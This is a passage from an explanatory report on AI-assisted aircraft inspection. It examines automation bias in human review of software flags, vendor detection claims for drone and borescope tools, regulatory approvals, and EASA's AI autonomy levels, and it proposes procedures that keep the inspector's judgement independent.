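| Bertović, weld defects | 92% | 99% | 42% | 94% |
| Huegli and colleagues, bombs | 75% | not reported | at least 60% to 72% | 90% to 93% |

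People nearly always confirmed flagged damage in these tasks, so differences in u explain most of the aid's shortfall. The u values reflect both automation bias and how hard the unflagged targets were to see. The difference in difficulty is probably why u was so much higher for mixed faults than for hard ones.

### Rare damage

People miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Someone who has looked at hundreds of pictures without finding anything tends to stop searching each one sooner, and may also want stronger evidence before reporting a doubtful mark.

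All of these experiments used a far higher share of targets than an inspector would see at work. Two thirds of the chocolate moulds were faulty, and 24% of the bags contained something prohibited. At real checkpoints, screeners see a prohibited item in about 2% to 4% of images, and the rate is that high only because the authorities run covert tests and insert artificial threats into the X-ray images. Huegli and colleagues expect wrong frames to do more harm in real working conditions than they did in the test, citing earlier experiments on visual search.

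Flags also make the remaining damage rarer. In the earlier example of an aircraft divided into 2,000 tiles, 1 in 200 tiles was damaged. Once the inspector has checked the 49 tiles the software flagged at the medium threshold, only one damaged tile remains among the other 1,951. Reviewing those tiles is much duller than inspecting the whole aircraft, and the inspector may do it for many aircraft in a row without finding anything.

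Better software makes this worse, because it leaves even less damage unflagged. The values of u in the table come from aids that missed 8% to 30% of the targets, and they may be too high for an aid that misses 2%. But a low u also matters less with such an aid. If s is 98% and c is 95%, the combined rate is 93% even when the inspector finds no unflagged damage. An airline has more reason to worry about a detector that is good enough for inspectors to stop searching but still misses one crack in five.

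### False flags

Inspectors may accept false flags as damage, or they may see so many that they begin to dismiss flags that mark real damage.

The trainees in Bertović's experiment accepted about half of the false alarms and half of the wrong sizes, but the participants in Dresden rarely accepted a false alarm. When the aid called a sound mould faulty, they agreed 6.7% of the time if a box marked the supposed fault and 9.5% of the time if there was no box, a difference that could be due to chance. The box showed them where to look, and they could see that a sound bar there looked like the other 80. Müller and colleagues point out that earlier studies with more ambiguous pictures found much greater harm from false alarms, and that a cue may also change how serious an ambiguous mark seems.

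Aircraft skin has many ambiguous marks, so the weld results are probably a better guide to aircraft inspection than the chocolate results. The sizing errors matter as much as the false alarms. If the limit is 2 mm and the software reports a 2.2 mm dent as 1.8 mm deep, an inspector who accepts that figure without measuring may release the aircraft with a dent over the limit.

Dismissing real alarms after too many false ones is called the cry-wolf effect, and it lowers c in the formula. Suppose an airline lowers the threshold so that the software flags 90% of the damage instead of 80%, but the extra false alarms make inspectors so impatient that they confirm only 75% of the correct flags instead of 95%. If u stays at 50%, the combined rate drops from 86% to 72.5%, even though the software misses half as much damage as before.

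Huegli's screeners didn't show this effect for bombs, although 40% of their alarms (32 of 80) were wrong. Their alarms were still more reliable than the flags in the tile example, about 82% of which were wrong.

The same person can both trust an aid too much and reject it when it is right. In Bertović's experiment, 52 of the 68 trainees made at least one correct entry wrong, mostly by changing a size. The trainees' review raised the aid's detection rate from about 91% to 94% but lowered the share of correctly sized defects from 94% to 86%. Bertović suspects that some of them misunderstood the sizing task.

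### Do explanations help?

The strongest evidence in favour of showing people where the AI detects a problem comes from a Siemens electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) had the workers of one shift inspect 200 product images each, for a total of 9,600 assessments. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless product for comparison and a quality score from a real AI model. The researchers gave some workers, chosen at random, a heat map as well, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image had most influenced the score.

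They repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table below gives the results, with false-alarm rates calculated from the published detection rates and balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of cases without lesions that were correctly cleared.

| | Score only | Score and heat map | AI alone |
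|---|---|---|---|
| Factory: defects found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Factory: false alarms on sound products | 4.8% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Radiology: lesions found | 90.4% | 90.4% | 71.4% |
| Radiology: false alarms on healthy X-rays | 32.2% | 22.8% | 7.0% |

In the factory, heat maps made workers better at judging the AI's verdicts. Workers with heat maps correctly overruled 96.9% of its wrong verdicts, compared with 86.4% for workers who had only the score, and were also more likely to follow its correct ones. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

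Workers with only a score found fewer defects than they would have by accepting every AI verdict, and workers with heat maps found almost exactly as many. Those with heat maps improved on the AI mainly by rejecting false alarms. All the workers had the AI's help, so the experiment doesn't show how much either version improved on unaided inspection.

The radiologists, by contrast, found far more lesions than the AI did, so they must have found at least two thirds of the lesions it missed. Heat maps didn't change their detection rate but reduced their false alarms. When the AI was wrong, the radiologists overruled it 50.8% of the time with a heat map and 57.7% without. The heat maps seem to have made them more inclined to agree with the AI in general, which helped on balance because the AI was usually right.

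The difference is probably due in part to how easily a person can check the explanation. A factory worker who sees a coloured patch over a missing component can confirm the fault by looking at the reference picture, but a radiologist who sees one over a faint shadow still has to decide what the shadow is. In their review, Romeo and Conti reach the related conclusion that people are more likely to trust an aid too much when its output is hard to verify. In aircraft inspection, checking a flag on a missing fastener resembles the factory worker's task, while checking a flag on a hairline mark in the paint resembles the radiologist's.

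The aid's accuracy also matters. The factory's AI had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%, so workers rarely saw a misleading heat map. The Dresden aid was wrong in 30% of the pictures, and the researchers deliberately included boxes in the wrong place. The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest, because both found an overall benefit from showing the location. For the hard chocolate faults, a correct box prevented about 31 misses per 100 faults and a misplaced one caused about 25, so more than 55% of the boxes on faulty pictures would have to be misplaced for the losses to exceed the gains. That assumes people would keep treating the boxes in the same way, which they probably wouldn't if most were wrong.

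An average of this kind also gives all faults equal weight. If the correct boxes are mostly on peeling paint and the misplaced ones mostly draw attention away from cracks, an airline could be less safe even though it finds more damage in total.

In the Dresden study, the aid was equally accurate in both experiments, but both its benefit and its harm were greater for hard faults. A correct box reduced misses by 14 points for mixed faults and 31 points for hard ones, while a misplaced box increased them by 10 and 25 points respectively. Flags are therefore likely to have their largest effects, good and bad, on the damage inspectors already find hardest.

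Romeo and Conti are more pessimistic about explanations. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users but often don't improve decisions or reduce automation bias. Both very technical and very simple explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people. Their review covers fields such as healthcare, law and public administration, where an explanation often gives the reasons for a recommendation. A box on a photograph also shortens the search, which accounted for most of the benefit in Dresden. A paragraph explaining why the software flagged a possible crack wouldn't necessarily have the same effect.

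### From chocolate and baggage to aircraft

None of these experiments tested aircraft inspectors. The engine practitioners in Aust and Pons's comparison judged the blade images without seeing the software's flags.

The experiment closest in setting to aircraft inspection simulated a drone inspection of a bridge. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection*, Dalilian and Nembhard (2024) recorded people's eye movements and other physical signals as they inspected with an AI that was 80% accurate and with no AI. Performance was related to alertness, mental effort and how people scanned the scene, and the paper concludes that the scanning patterns associated with missed information should be considered separately for each condition. The abstract gives no detection rates, so it doesn't indicate whether the AI helped. The result is still a reason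 not to assume that a good way to search ordinary photographs is also the best way to search flagged ones.

Aircraft inspectors differ from the people in these experiments in ways that could change the results in either direction. They have more time than the five seconds allowed in Dresden; the inspector in Mighty's drone trial took about 23 seconds per picture. They can also check a doubtful mark on the aircraft itself. But the damage they look for is much rarer, and many more marks resemble it.

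The effect of flags also depends on the inspector's skill. Müller and colleagues cite research on mammography in which computer cues improved the performance of less able readers and worsened that of the most able. The formula shows how this could happen: if two inspectors respond to the flags in the same way and both reach a combined rate of 86%, the one who finds 75% alone improves, while the one who finds 90% alone gets worse. The Sandia inspectors differed enough that a single airline could easily employ both kinds.

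For cracks, the available numbers are close to the break-even point, where inspectors find as many with flags as without. If software flags 59.5% of cracks, as J-DDL did, and an inspector confirms 95% of those, the inspector needs to find about 46% of the unflagged cracks to match a detection rate of 75% without software. People found 48% of the unflagged faults in the harder Dresden experiment and 42% in Bertović's.

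## Which systems are in use, and what has been approved?

Aviation authorities have accepted drone photographs as a way for inspectors to look at an aircraft, but they don't appear to let inspectors rely on automatic detection to skip any of the photographs. Dejan Borota, chief executive of Mainblades, said in 2025 that current approvals "still require people to manually look at photos" (Aviation Week, *Aircraft Inspections With Drones Accelerate Toward Next Evolution*). Von der Goltz describes a way of using the same company's software in which the operator only verifies the AI's suggestions, which goes further than the approvals Borota describes.

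The FAA and its Swiss counterpart do not seem to have published the approval documents, so most public information about the terms comes from the companies that hold the approvals.

### Two routes to approval

Matthieu Claybrough, who runs the French drone company Donecle, told Aviation Week that there are two ways to get a drone accepted. An airline or maintenance company can write the drone into its own maintenance manual and show its national authority that the method is equivalent to a traditional inspection. One document can then cover every aircraft type the company maintains, but no other company can use it. Alternatively, the aircraft manufacturer can test the drone and add it to the aircraft's manual as another way to do a particular task. Manufacturers usually do this for one task or one aircraft type at a time, but the result is valid worldwide.

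| Accepted by | Date | Drone | Inspection | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus | 2021 | Donecle | Lightning strikes, upper areas of the A320 family | Any operator of the type |
| FAA | February 2024 | Mainblades | Visual inspection after an event, starting with lightning strikes | Delta Air Lines |
| Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation | May 2024 | Donecle | General visual inspection "by images" | Jet Aviation |
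| Boeing | October 2024 | Donecle | General visual inspection of zones of the 737-800 | Any operator of the type |

Airbus and Boeing have also approved Mainblades' drone, according to Aviation Week. The FAA told the magazine that it had authorized United Airlines to use drones for inspections after specific events, and Singapore's aviation authority has authorized ST Engineering Aerospace.

On either route, the basic comparison is between a person looking at photographs and a person looking at the aircraft. This matters even without AI. In a small experiment by Aust, Mitrovic and Pons, people judged dents in the face of a blade much less accurately on screen than in person. Detection software needs a separate test, because a drone can pass this comparison without providing any evidence about the software.

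### Delta after a lightning strike

Delta began exploring drones seriously in 2017 and stepped up its testing in 2021, after choosing Mainblades as its partner. It sent its data to the FAA in the autumn of 2023, and the FAA accepted the plan in February 2024. That June, Delta added drone inspections to the maintenance manual for its whole mainline fleet, as Aviation Week's *Delta Obtains FAA Acceptance For Drone Inspections On Mainline Fleet* reports.

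After a lightning strike, the drone follows a preset path around the aircraft and takes hundreds of overlapping photographs. Delta's technicians and inspectors review every one, starting while the drone is still flying, and decide whether the aircraft is fit to return to service. They can do this in the hangar or outdoors at Atlanta, Detroit and Minneapolis.

To satisfy the FAA, Delta ran an experiment comparing drone inspections with traditional ones across different shifts, technicians and aircraft types, and invited the FAA to watch. This is probably the best evidence any airline has collected on the subject. But Delta doesn't seem to have published the results, so the public can't tell how many lightning marks its technicians found in the photographs, how many they found in person, or whether they were the same marks.

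Delta left automatic detection out of its application. Before the FAA's decision, Delta engineering manager John Mathis said in Aviation Week's *Delta TechOps Drives Progress On Drone Inspections*, "We are not seeking approvals for the use of machine learning." His colleague Emma Galarza said that Delta might later use software to pick out the photographs a person needs to review, which would be filtering. The roughly 3,000 photographs from Delta's trials could help train that software, but they would be a small training set because most pictures of an airliner show no damage.

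Delta claims in *Industry first* that drones will help its staff make decisions "up to 82% faster", but gives no baseline or number of inspections. If the baseline is the 16 labour-hours that Delta quotes for a manual inspection, an 82% cut leaves about 2.9 hours. Borota estimates that people take 20 to 30 seconds to assess each photograph, so a set of 500 would take 2.8 to 4.2 hours, which makes 2.9 hours possible but optimistic.

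Press reports often make a misleading comparison between the 16 labour-hours and the time the drone needs to photograph an aircraft, which is under 90 minutes for a narrowbody. Labour-hours add up everyone's time, so four people working for four hours make 16, and the flight time leaves out most of the review.

### Jet Aviation and the word "AI"

The Swiss approval could most easily be mistaken for an approval of AI. The headline of the announcement by Jet Aviation (2024), a business-jet company, refers to the use of an "automated drone" for "regulated inspections by images", but the text says that the authority approved the company's "automated drone and AI technology". Donecle, which supplies the drone and the software, mentions only automated drones in its description of the approval.

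Jet Aviation's *AI Drone Inspections for Aircraft Maintenance*, a page advertising the service, describes an analysis made with Donecle's software and "validated by inspector". Most likely, the authority knew the process included software and accepted it because an inspector checks the result. The company doesn't specify whether the inspector must open every photograph or only the flagged ones, and the arithmetic in the previous section shows how much this matters.

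The same page advertises that the system detects defects down to 1 mm² in area and 0.1 mm in depth, but gives no detection rate, number of defects or outside test. The smallest mark a system has detected can be smaller than its a90, the size it finds 90% of the time. The depth figure needs more explanation than the area figure because depth can't be measured reliably from a single photograph.

Jet Aviation has since brought the service to the United States, but only for inspections that aviation law doesn't regulate, such as those before a sale or for an insurance claim, according to The Air Charter Journal's *Jet Aviation Launches Automated Drone and AI Technology for Aircraft Inspections*. This fits Claybrough's point that an operator's approval is local.

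### The Airbus and Boeing manuals

Airbus took three years to qualify Donecle's drone for the A320. AviTrader's *Donecle announces new AMM task for A320 aircraft* (2021) describes a theoretical analysis, laboratory tests on panels with several paint schemes, and inspections by five airlines on three continents. Each airline inspected aircraft both manually and by drone to compare the results. Airbus reviewed the data and shared it with EASA and the FAA, which both gave feedback. Including different paint schemes was sensible because paint greatly affects inspection by both people and software. The results of this comparison aren't public either.

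The task covers the fuselage above the cabin floor, the tail and the upper surfaces of the wings. The belly and the undersides of the wings still need a separate inspection. The drone finishes in under 45 minutes, and Donecle's software displays the roughly 1,000 photographs that someone has to check. The company calls this display a filter, but it seems to select photographs by whether they belong to the task, not by whether they show possible damage.

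Checking them takes one to two hours, depending on the inspector's experience and how dirty the aircraft is. That is 3.6 to 7.2 seconds per photograph, far less than Borota's 20 to 30 seconds or the 23 seconds in Mighty's trial. Looking for one kind of damage is quicker than looking for any kind, which may explain much of the difference. The pace is still close to that of the Dresden experiments, where people missed many of the hard faults without boxes to guide them.

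Boeing's listing is broader. Donecle says it covers zonal inspections of the 737-800, which are general visual inspections of everything in an area for any obvious damage, not just lightning marks. Inspectors normally work within touching distance, so a listing in the manufacturer's manual gives an airline a much firmer basis for using a camera several metres away.

### Trials at airlines and air bases

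Japan Airlines is testing the same Donecle drone in its hangars. *Japão testa drones autônomos para inspeção de aviões* (Cardoso, 2026) reports that the airline has been comparing conventional visual inspections with the drone's photographs since late June 2026. The software can identify, map and measure possible damage, but maintenance staff analyse the photographs. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation, the airline wants to verify that the method works under its own maintenance conditions, and later phases will involve Japan's transport ministry. The airline announced the project on 11 September and has not yet reported results.

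A drone already listed in the Airbus and Boeing manuals may still need another comparison, because the manuals cover particular tasks and this airline's lighting, paint and staff may differ from those in the manufacturers' tests. The Sandia inspectors' results varied considerably even on the same aircraft.

*Autonomous Inspection* (Ransick, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) describes drone inspection work on the C-17, a large military transport, at Joint Base Pearl Harbor-Hickam in Hawaii. Proxim, a company owned by Near Earth Autonomy, supplies the drone system, and Boeing's Automated Damage Detection Software analyses the pictures. The partners now offer the system to military and commercial customers for any type of aircraft. Boeing had extended its drone inspections to the Lockheed C-5 by January 2024, according to *Boeing expands drone exams to Lockheed C-5 with eye on broader fleet* (Demarest,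 2024).

The abstract of the 2026 paper calls the result an "enhanced" general visual inspection but doesn't give a detection rate or false-alarm rate, or say who reviews the flags. The claim that the software works on any aircraft especially needs support, because detectors in other studies lost accuracy when only the lighting or the production batch changed. The US Air Force decides for itself whether its aircraft are fit to fly, so its use of the system wouldn't give an airline permission to use it.

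Some of the most striking figures measure only speed, not how much damage is found. Korean Air claims that flying four drones together reduces inspection time by 75% compared with one drone, which is exactly the reduction expected from dividing the same flight among four drones. CAPA's *Air Europa and Donecle partner to deploy automated aircraft inspection drones* repeats the airline LATAM's claim that Donecle's drone cut inspections from about eight hours to 40 minutes. If the 40 minutes covers only the flight, it leaves out most of the work.

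### What the drone companies want next

Both drone companies have detection software. Borota said in 2025 that some of Mainblades' customers used it to shorten their viewing time, though "it's still a manual review". The company hopes to reduce the time per photograph from 20–30 seconds to under 10.

In the first of two phases Claybrough described for Donecle, technicians and software work together, because he believes that technicians are better at noticing large or unusual damage and that AI is better at finding small cracks and lightning strikes. He gave no figures to support this. It may be true of Donecle's software, but J-DDL missed many cracks, and the Airbus detector in the MLEAP project missed several of the few lightning strikes in its test.

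Later, the AI would remove "the easy images" from the review, perhaps 500 out of 1,000, which would save about half of the inspector's time. Mainblades' target of under 10 seconds per photograph would save at least as much time, and a person would still see every photograph. However, a person who spends a few seconds on an unflagged photograph may not search it properly, so the difference in safety between the two approaches could be smaller than it seems. An airline would have to measure how much unflagged damage its inspectors find at that speed.

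Regulators have had few chances to rule on either idea. Alan Foo of Singapore's aviation authority said that nobody had asked to use AI in drone inspections there. A company that asked would have to show results similar to or better than an aircraft engineer's. Claybrough didn't expect fully qualified AI to complete inspection tasks until around 2028.

Automatic flagging has moved faster for paint. The coatings company AkzoNobel offers a service in which software flags visible wear in up to 600 photographs from Donecle's drone (AviationPros, *AkzoNobel Highlights New Drone-Based Inspection Tool for Aircraft Paint Maintenance*). A second drone touches the surface to measure the paint's thickness, colour and gloss. The results are used to decide when to repaint. Missing some wear would usually mean repainting a little late, so paint inspection is a good way to gain experience with the software,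 but success there wouldn't show that it can find cracks.

### GE's Blade Inspection Tool

Borescope software faces a smaller obstacle than drones because engine inspectors already work from a screen. The software can flag possible damage on the image without changing where the inspector stands or what the camera sees. GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies, Rolls-Royce and Pratt & Whitney have all announced AI for borescope inspections, but none has announced that an authority lets inspectors rely on the AI's output.

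GE's tool also changes the camera setup. A technician fixes cameras in the engine's borescope ports and turns the engine by hand or with a motor (GE Aerospace, *Blade Inspection Toolkit*). The software extracts images of the blades in the first two stages of the high-pressure turbine, just behind the combustion chamber, for a technician to review. GE Aerospace had used the tool on its GEnx engine for about three years when it began supplying it for the LEAP, which powers many newer narrowbody aircraft (GE Aerospace, 2025).

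GE Aerospace claims that the tool cuts a standard borescope inspection from 3 hours to 1.5, but doesn't give the number of engines or inspectors behind those figures. The fixed cameras alone could account for much of the saving, because nobody has to steer a probe from blade to blade. GE also claims better accuracy but publishes no detection rate, false-alarm rate or independent test.

The AI guides which images the technician reviews. If the software drops whole blades because they look sound, it is filtering, and nobody will see damage on those blades. If it picks the clearest image of every blade, the technician still sees them all, but only from the chosen angle. That can also hide damage, as it did when Aust, Pons and Mitrovic photographed missing edge material from an unhelpful angle. GE's description suggests the second approach more than the first, but it isn't detailed enough to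 be sure.

### What "34% higher detection" could mean

GE and Waygate, a borescope maker, have made the most specific performance claim for any of these products. Their jointly developed software flags defects in an engine's high-pressure compressor. GE supplied inspection videos that yielded thousands of training images, and its specialists checked the labels. The software uses a series of video images to confirm a detection, which should rule out some brief reflections.

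*GE Aerospace, Waygate Technologies to Deliver new AI-assisted Commercial Jet Engine Borescope* (Alhart, 2024) reports that the detection rate increased by 33.6% and precision by 13.5% compared with version 4.1 of Waygate's software. The companies don't give the rates themselves, the number of defects in the test or the result of any outside check.

Even so, the increase implies that version 4.1 missed at least a quarter of the defects in the test. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so if the new rate is 1.336 times the old one, the old one was at most 75%. If the companies meant an increase of 33.6 percentage points, it was at most 66.4%. The new version might find nearly all the defects, or it might have improved from 45% to 60%.

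The companies also summarize the gain in precision as a reduction in false alerts of over 13%. These are different measures, because precision depends on the number of correct flags as well as false ones. Suppose there are 100 defects, of which the old version finds 60 and the new one finds 80. With a 13.5% relative increase in precision, the number of false alerts depends on where precision started:

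| Old precision | New precision | False alerts from the old version | False alerts from the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34% | 140 | 155 |
| 50% | 57% | 60 | 61 |
| 80% | 91% | 15 | 8 |

The same improvement could therefore mean more false alerts, about the same number or roughly half as many. If the companies meant percentage points, false alerts would fall in all three cases, by 10% to 57%. The software has probably improved, since both measures went up, but an airline can't work out how many defects the software will miss or how many false alerts inspectors will have to check.

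The companies also predict that all users will have a higher probability of detection and less mental fatigue, but they report no test with inspectors to support this.

In April 2026, GE and Waygate added templates for inspecting the GEnx's high-pressure turbine blades. Aviation Week's *New AI-Guided Engine Borescope Inspection Tool* describes how the borescope's screen shows a recommended view and probe tip, then overlays an outline to help the inspector position each blade. This guidance may also improve detection because it controls the viewpoint, which clearly affected the blade detectors that Wang and colleagues tested.

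### Rolls-Royce, Pratt & Whitney and Japan Airlines

Rolls-Royce uses similar overlays to standardize images of high-pressure turbine blades. Its *Intelligent borescope method* describes AI that identifies wear and helps with "sentencing", the decision to accept or reject what the inspection has found. This is closer to the inspector's own judgement than flagging possible damage is. Wrongly suggesting that a worn blade is within limits could do more harm than failing to flag it, because the inspector may dismiss wear they have already seen. Rolls-Royce claims "exceptional precision" but gives no figures, and doesn't explain how its inspectors use the suggestions.

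Japan Airlines has developed a borescope system with the software company CRESCO. It extracts an image of each turbine blade from the video, marks damage automatically and lets staff compare the blade with earlier inspections, according to Japan Airlines' *Launch of Jointly Developed System to Accelerate DX for Aircraft Engine Inspections*. The comparison could be especially useful because a mark that has grown since the last inspection deserves attention even if it is small. The comparison depends on matching images of the same blade each time, and the airline hasn't published accuracy figures for the matching or the damage marking.

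In July 2026, RTX (2026) announced the purchase of Aiir Innovations by its subsidiary Pratt & Whitney. Aiir, based in Amsterdam, makes software that analyses borescope video. AviTrader's *Aiir Innovations technology part of major upgrade for flagship borescope* (2022) reports that Waygate had agreed that year to put a version of the software into one of its borescopes to detect defects in still images.

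Pratt & Whitney already uses the software on the V2500, the engine whose compressor blades Aust and Pons used to compare people with software. Epstein reports in *Pratt & Whitney Adds AI to Borescope Inspections after Latest Purchase* that the company has also finished pilot tests on its geared turbofan and on the F135 military engine. The company claims the software makes assessments faster and more accurate but gives no detection rate, comparison group or independent check.

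It also says that the software adapts to inspectors' feedback and becomes more accurate over time. Accuracy will improve only if the feedback is correct. The inspectors who passed the cracked blade from United flight 1175 had labelled its warning sign "paint", and software that learned from that label would have become more likely to dismiss similar signs. Better feedback would come from what engineers find when they take the engine apart, including on blades that the inspector and the software both passed.

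## What keeps the inspector's finding authoritative in practice?

The inspector has formal authority over the finding because only a qualified person may sign it. To exercise that authority, the inspector also needs the pictures, enough time to look at them, a way to reach the aircraft, and the freedom to disagree with the software. If an airline gave an inspector 400 photographs and 40 minutes, the inspector would have six seconds per photograph, compared with the roughly 23 seconds the inspector took in the Boeing drone trial. The inspector would still sign for the whole aircraft but would have to rely on the software's flags for most of it.

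Staff shortages make it more likely that inspectors will lack time to check the pictures the AI didn't flag. The abstract of *Trust in AI in commercial aviation maintenance*, a survey of maintenance workers, describes AI as a rapid answer to a technician shortage that forecasters expect to last another 20 years. If an airline uses the time AI saves to assign each inspector more aircraft, an inspector may have to delay a flight to spend another hour on the unflagged pictures.

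In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warned that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested that authorities ask whether the person's expected role is realistic.

### EASA's AI levels

EASA's Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper, Issue 2 (2024) isn't binding, but it gives developers an early view of what the agency may require. It sorts AI systems by how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without someone else's approval.

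| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information for a person | Full |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | Full |
| 2A | Decides or acts, while a person can check and override every step | Full |
| 2B | Takes some decisions and actions by itself, while a person monitors and can step in | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts by itself, while a person can override it when alerted | Limited |
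| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | None |

The level definitions don't name ranking, marking or filtering, but they are fairly clear about the first two. Level 1A includes organising information according to some criterion, so it covers ranking. It probably also covers drawing a plain box around a mark. If the software adds that the damage is beyond limits and needs repair, it is supporting a decision, which is Level 1B.

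Filtering is harder to classify. Level 1 AI can't make decisions, but software that withholds a picture has in effect decided that the picture shows no damage worth an inspector's attention. This resembles Level 2A if the inspector can open the withheld pictures and has time to check them. If nobody ever opens them, it looks more like Level 3B for those pictures, even though a person signs at the end.

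A supplier would have only a weak argument for classifying the filter at a lower level. EASA tells developers to classify a system by the overall task it shares with the user, and warns that dividing the system into small functions may give too high a level. The supplier could therefore argue that the task is the whole inspection, that the inspector decides its outcome, and that the filter only organises information. But judging whether each area is damaged is the task itself, not a small function within it. EASA also tells developers to assume the higher level when in doubt.

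Another limitation of the levels is that each system gets one fixed level, based on the most it can do. A ranking tool therefore stays at Level 1A even when a rushed inspector stops after the first 100 pictures, which means the software has in effect filtered out the rest. An airline can detect this only by looking at how its inspectors work.

### EASA's damage-detection example

One worked example in the Concept Paper, "Damage detection in images", concerns a portable infrared camera for inspecting composite structures. An inspector warms the part and photographs it in a colder room, and defects such as trapped water show up because they hold and conduct heat differently. The software highlights areas of interest and gives the type and severity of the damage. It could also show earlier repairs and the damage allowed at that spot, which inspectors now look up in handbooks. EASA considers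 the same approach suitable for ordinary photographs, including those from drones.

EASA puts this system at Level 1B. It helps the inspector decide whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a closer inspection or repair. The inspector makes the final decision and signs for it. EASA says higher levels would be technically possible later but would require changes to the rules and the current maintenance philosophy.

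The example limits each version of the software to the structures, materials and types of damage it was trained on. Before using it, the maintenance company would train the model on samples defined by the aircraft manufacturer, then show that it classifies all those samples correctly. EASA compares this to calibrating other test equipment, but it is a weaker check because a model can memorise its training samples. A fair check would need samples that were not used in training, including dirty and badly lit ones.

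EASA also identifies the main human risk, which is that inspectors may check a detail less thoroughly when they trust the software and it has classed that detail as sound. It responds that safety management systems already deal with human factors as long as a person makes the final decision. This response relies heavily on the final decision, which automation bias affects.

Under the general objectives, a system at Level 1B or above should give explanations that are understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. It should also calculate a confidence level for its outputs, and the developer should document which tasks belong to the software and which to the person. For human error at Level 1, EASA starts from its existing rule for flight decks, which requires designers to make errors less likely and help the crew deal with those that still occur.

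EASA requires no special explanations for Level 1A systems because it expects them not to change how people work. That expectation is doubtful for image inspection, because even a plain red box changed where people looked in the Dresden experiments.

### What EASA has proposed since

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) reports that the public had three months to comment. These specifications are general. A second proposal will link them to the existing rules for each part of aviation, according to EASA's comments in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

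EASA told Halldale that the proposal would limit how critical an AI system's function can be and bar the system from learning while in use. Developers would have to retrain it separately and release each new version through a controlled change. Organisations would also have to monitor performance in service and keep traceable records. Pratt & Whitney says its borescope software adapts to inspectors' feedback. If these limits applied to that software, the company could still collect the feedback, but the model couldn't update itself between engines.

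In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a draft of Issue 3 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds Level 3, which includes operations where the user is remote or absent. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* outlines the agency's plans for 2024 to 2027, which include work on AI tools as a separate subject.

The work on tools may matter more to inspectors than the levels do. EASA explains in its 2026 conference paper that a tool may not need qualification, meaning formal proof that it is fit for its use, if someone "fully and independently" verifies its output. If people rely on the output in a safety-related activity without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that depends on the risk.

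Filtering would clearly need qualification under this principle, since nobody checks the withheld pictures. Whether marking would need it is less clear. The software's output includes the places it leaves unmarked, so the inspector has to search those too to verify it fully, and an inspector who sees the boxes before searching isn't fully independent. An airline that wants to avoid qualification therefore has a practical reason to have the inspector search before seeing the boxes.

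Developers still lack an agreed way to meet EASA's objectives. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify the tools and methods for achieving these objectives. They expected an industry standard on certifying AI, ED-324/ARP6983, to appear in 2026.

### Where the FAA stands

The FAA is at an earlier stage. In its first roadmap for AI safety, it acknowledges that the aviation industry has no method for assuring the safety of AI, and sets out principles and priorities for introducing AI safely. The agency drew on meetings with industry in 2023 and 2024, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance says UAS could help shape policy*.

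According to Delta, the FAA office that oversees the airline accepted its drone inspections for a process in which people still evaluate the photographs. That acceptance doesn't settle how the FAA would treat filtering software. Delta has been talking to regulators about such software, Aviation Week reports, but the outcome isn't public. For now, an airline's own procedures are the main protection for the inspector's judgement.

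### Look first, or see the flags first?

The most reliable way to keep the inspector's judgement independent is to have them search the pictures and record their findings before they see the software's flags, which then serve as a second check.

In the earlier example of 200 damaged places, half are easy to see and half are hard. An inspector working alone finds 95 of the easy ones and 55 of the hard ones. The software flags about 34 of the 50 they miss, and the inspector confirms 95% of those, bringing the total to about 182, or 91%. The rate was 86% when the inspector saw the flags from the start and searched the rest less carefully. The 91% figure depends on the software and the inspector missing places independently within each group, and on the inspector judging a flag fairly after already passing the mark. Both assumptions are probably optimistic.

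Inspectors who search the photographs before seeing the AI's flags save no search time, and they have to check the flags afterwards. For 400 photographs, the search takes about two and a half hours at 23 seconds each, and checking 60 flags adds another half hour. An airline might therefore reserve this method for areas where a missed crack would be dangerous, such as door corners, and show the flags from the start elsewhere.

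### Areas, pictures and the aircraft

The task card should list the areas to inspect, and the inspector should close the task area by area. If the screen shows "12 of 12 flags reviewed", the inspector can easily feel finished when most of the aircraft has not been properly inspected. Keeping every area in the task means saving less time than promised.

The inspector also needs a map showing which areas have usable pictures, which have only unusable ones, and which the camera missed. Software can detect blurred pictures fairly easily, but detecting that a sharp picture lies outside the conditions it was trained for, such as an unfamiliar paint scheme, is much harder. EASA expects developers to monitor for this, but concedes that it is far more complicated for images than for simple sensor data. Some areas will need another flight or an inspection by eye, sometimes because the software was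 too cautious and flagged a usable picture.

When an inspector can't tell from a picture whether a mark is damage, they have to go to the aircraft. This removes some of the benefit of drones, which Delta values for keeping staff from working at height. The airline also still needs a lift nearby and someone qualified to use it. If the nearest lift is an hour away and the aircraft leaves in 40 minutes, the inspector will be under pressure to decide from the picture.

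### Disagreeing with the software

An inspector must be able to reject any flag and add any mark the software left out. If accepting a flag takes one click but rejecting it takes a written explanation, a tired inspector will accept more flags. Asking for a short reason in both cases is fairer, though slower.

The software's flag and the inspector's finding belong in separate records. If the finding overwrites the flag, nobody can later tell whether the software or the inspector found the damage. EASA wants records that let someone reconstruct the system's inputs, its outputs and how the user interacted with it, so that organisations can spot trends and investigate accidents.

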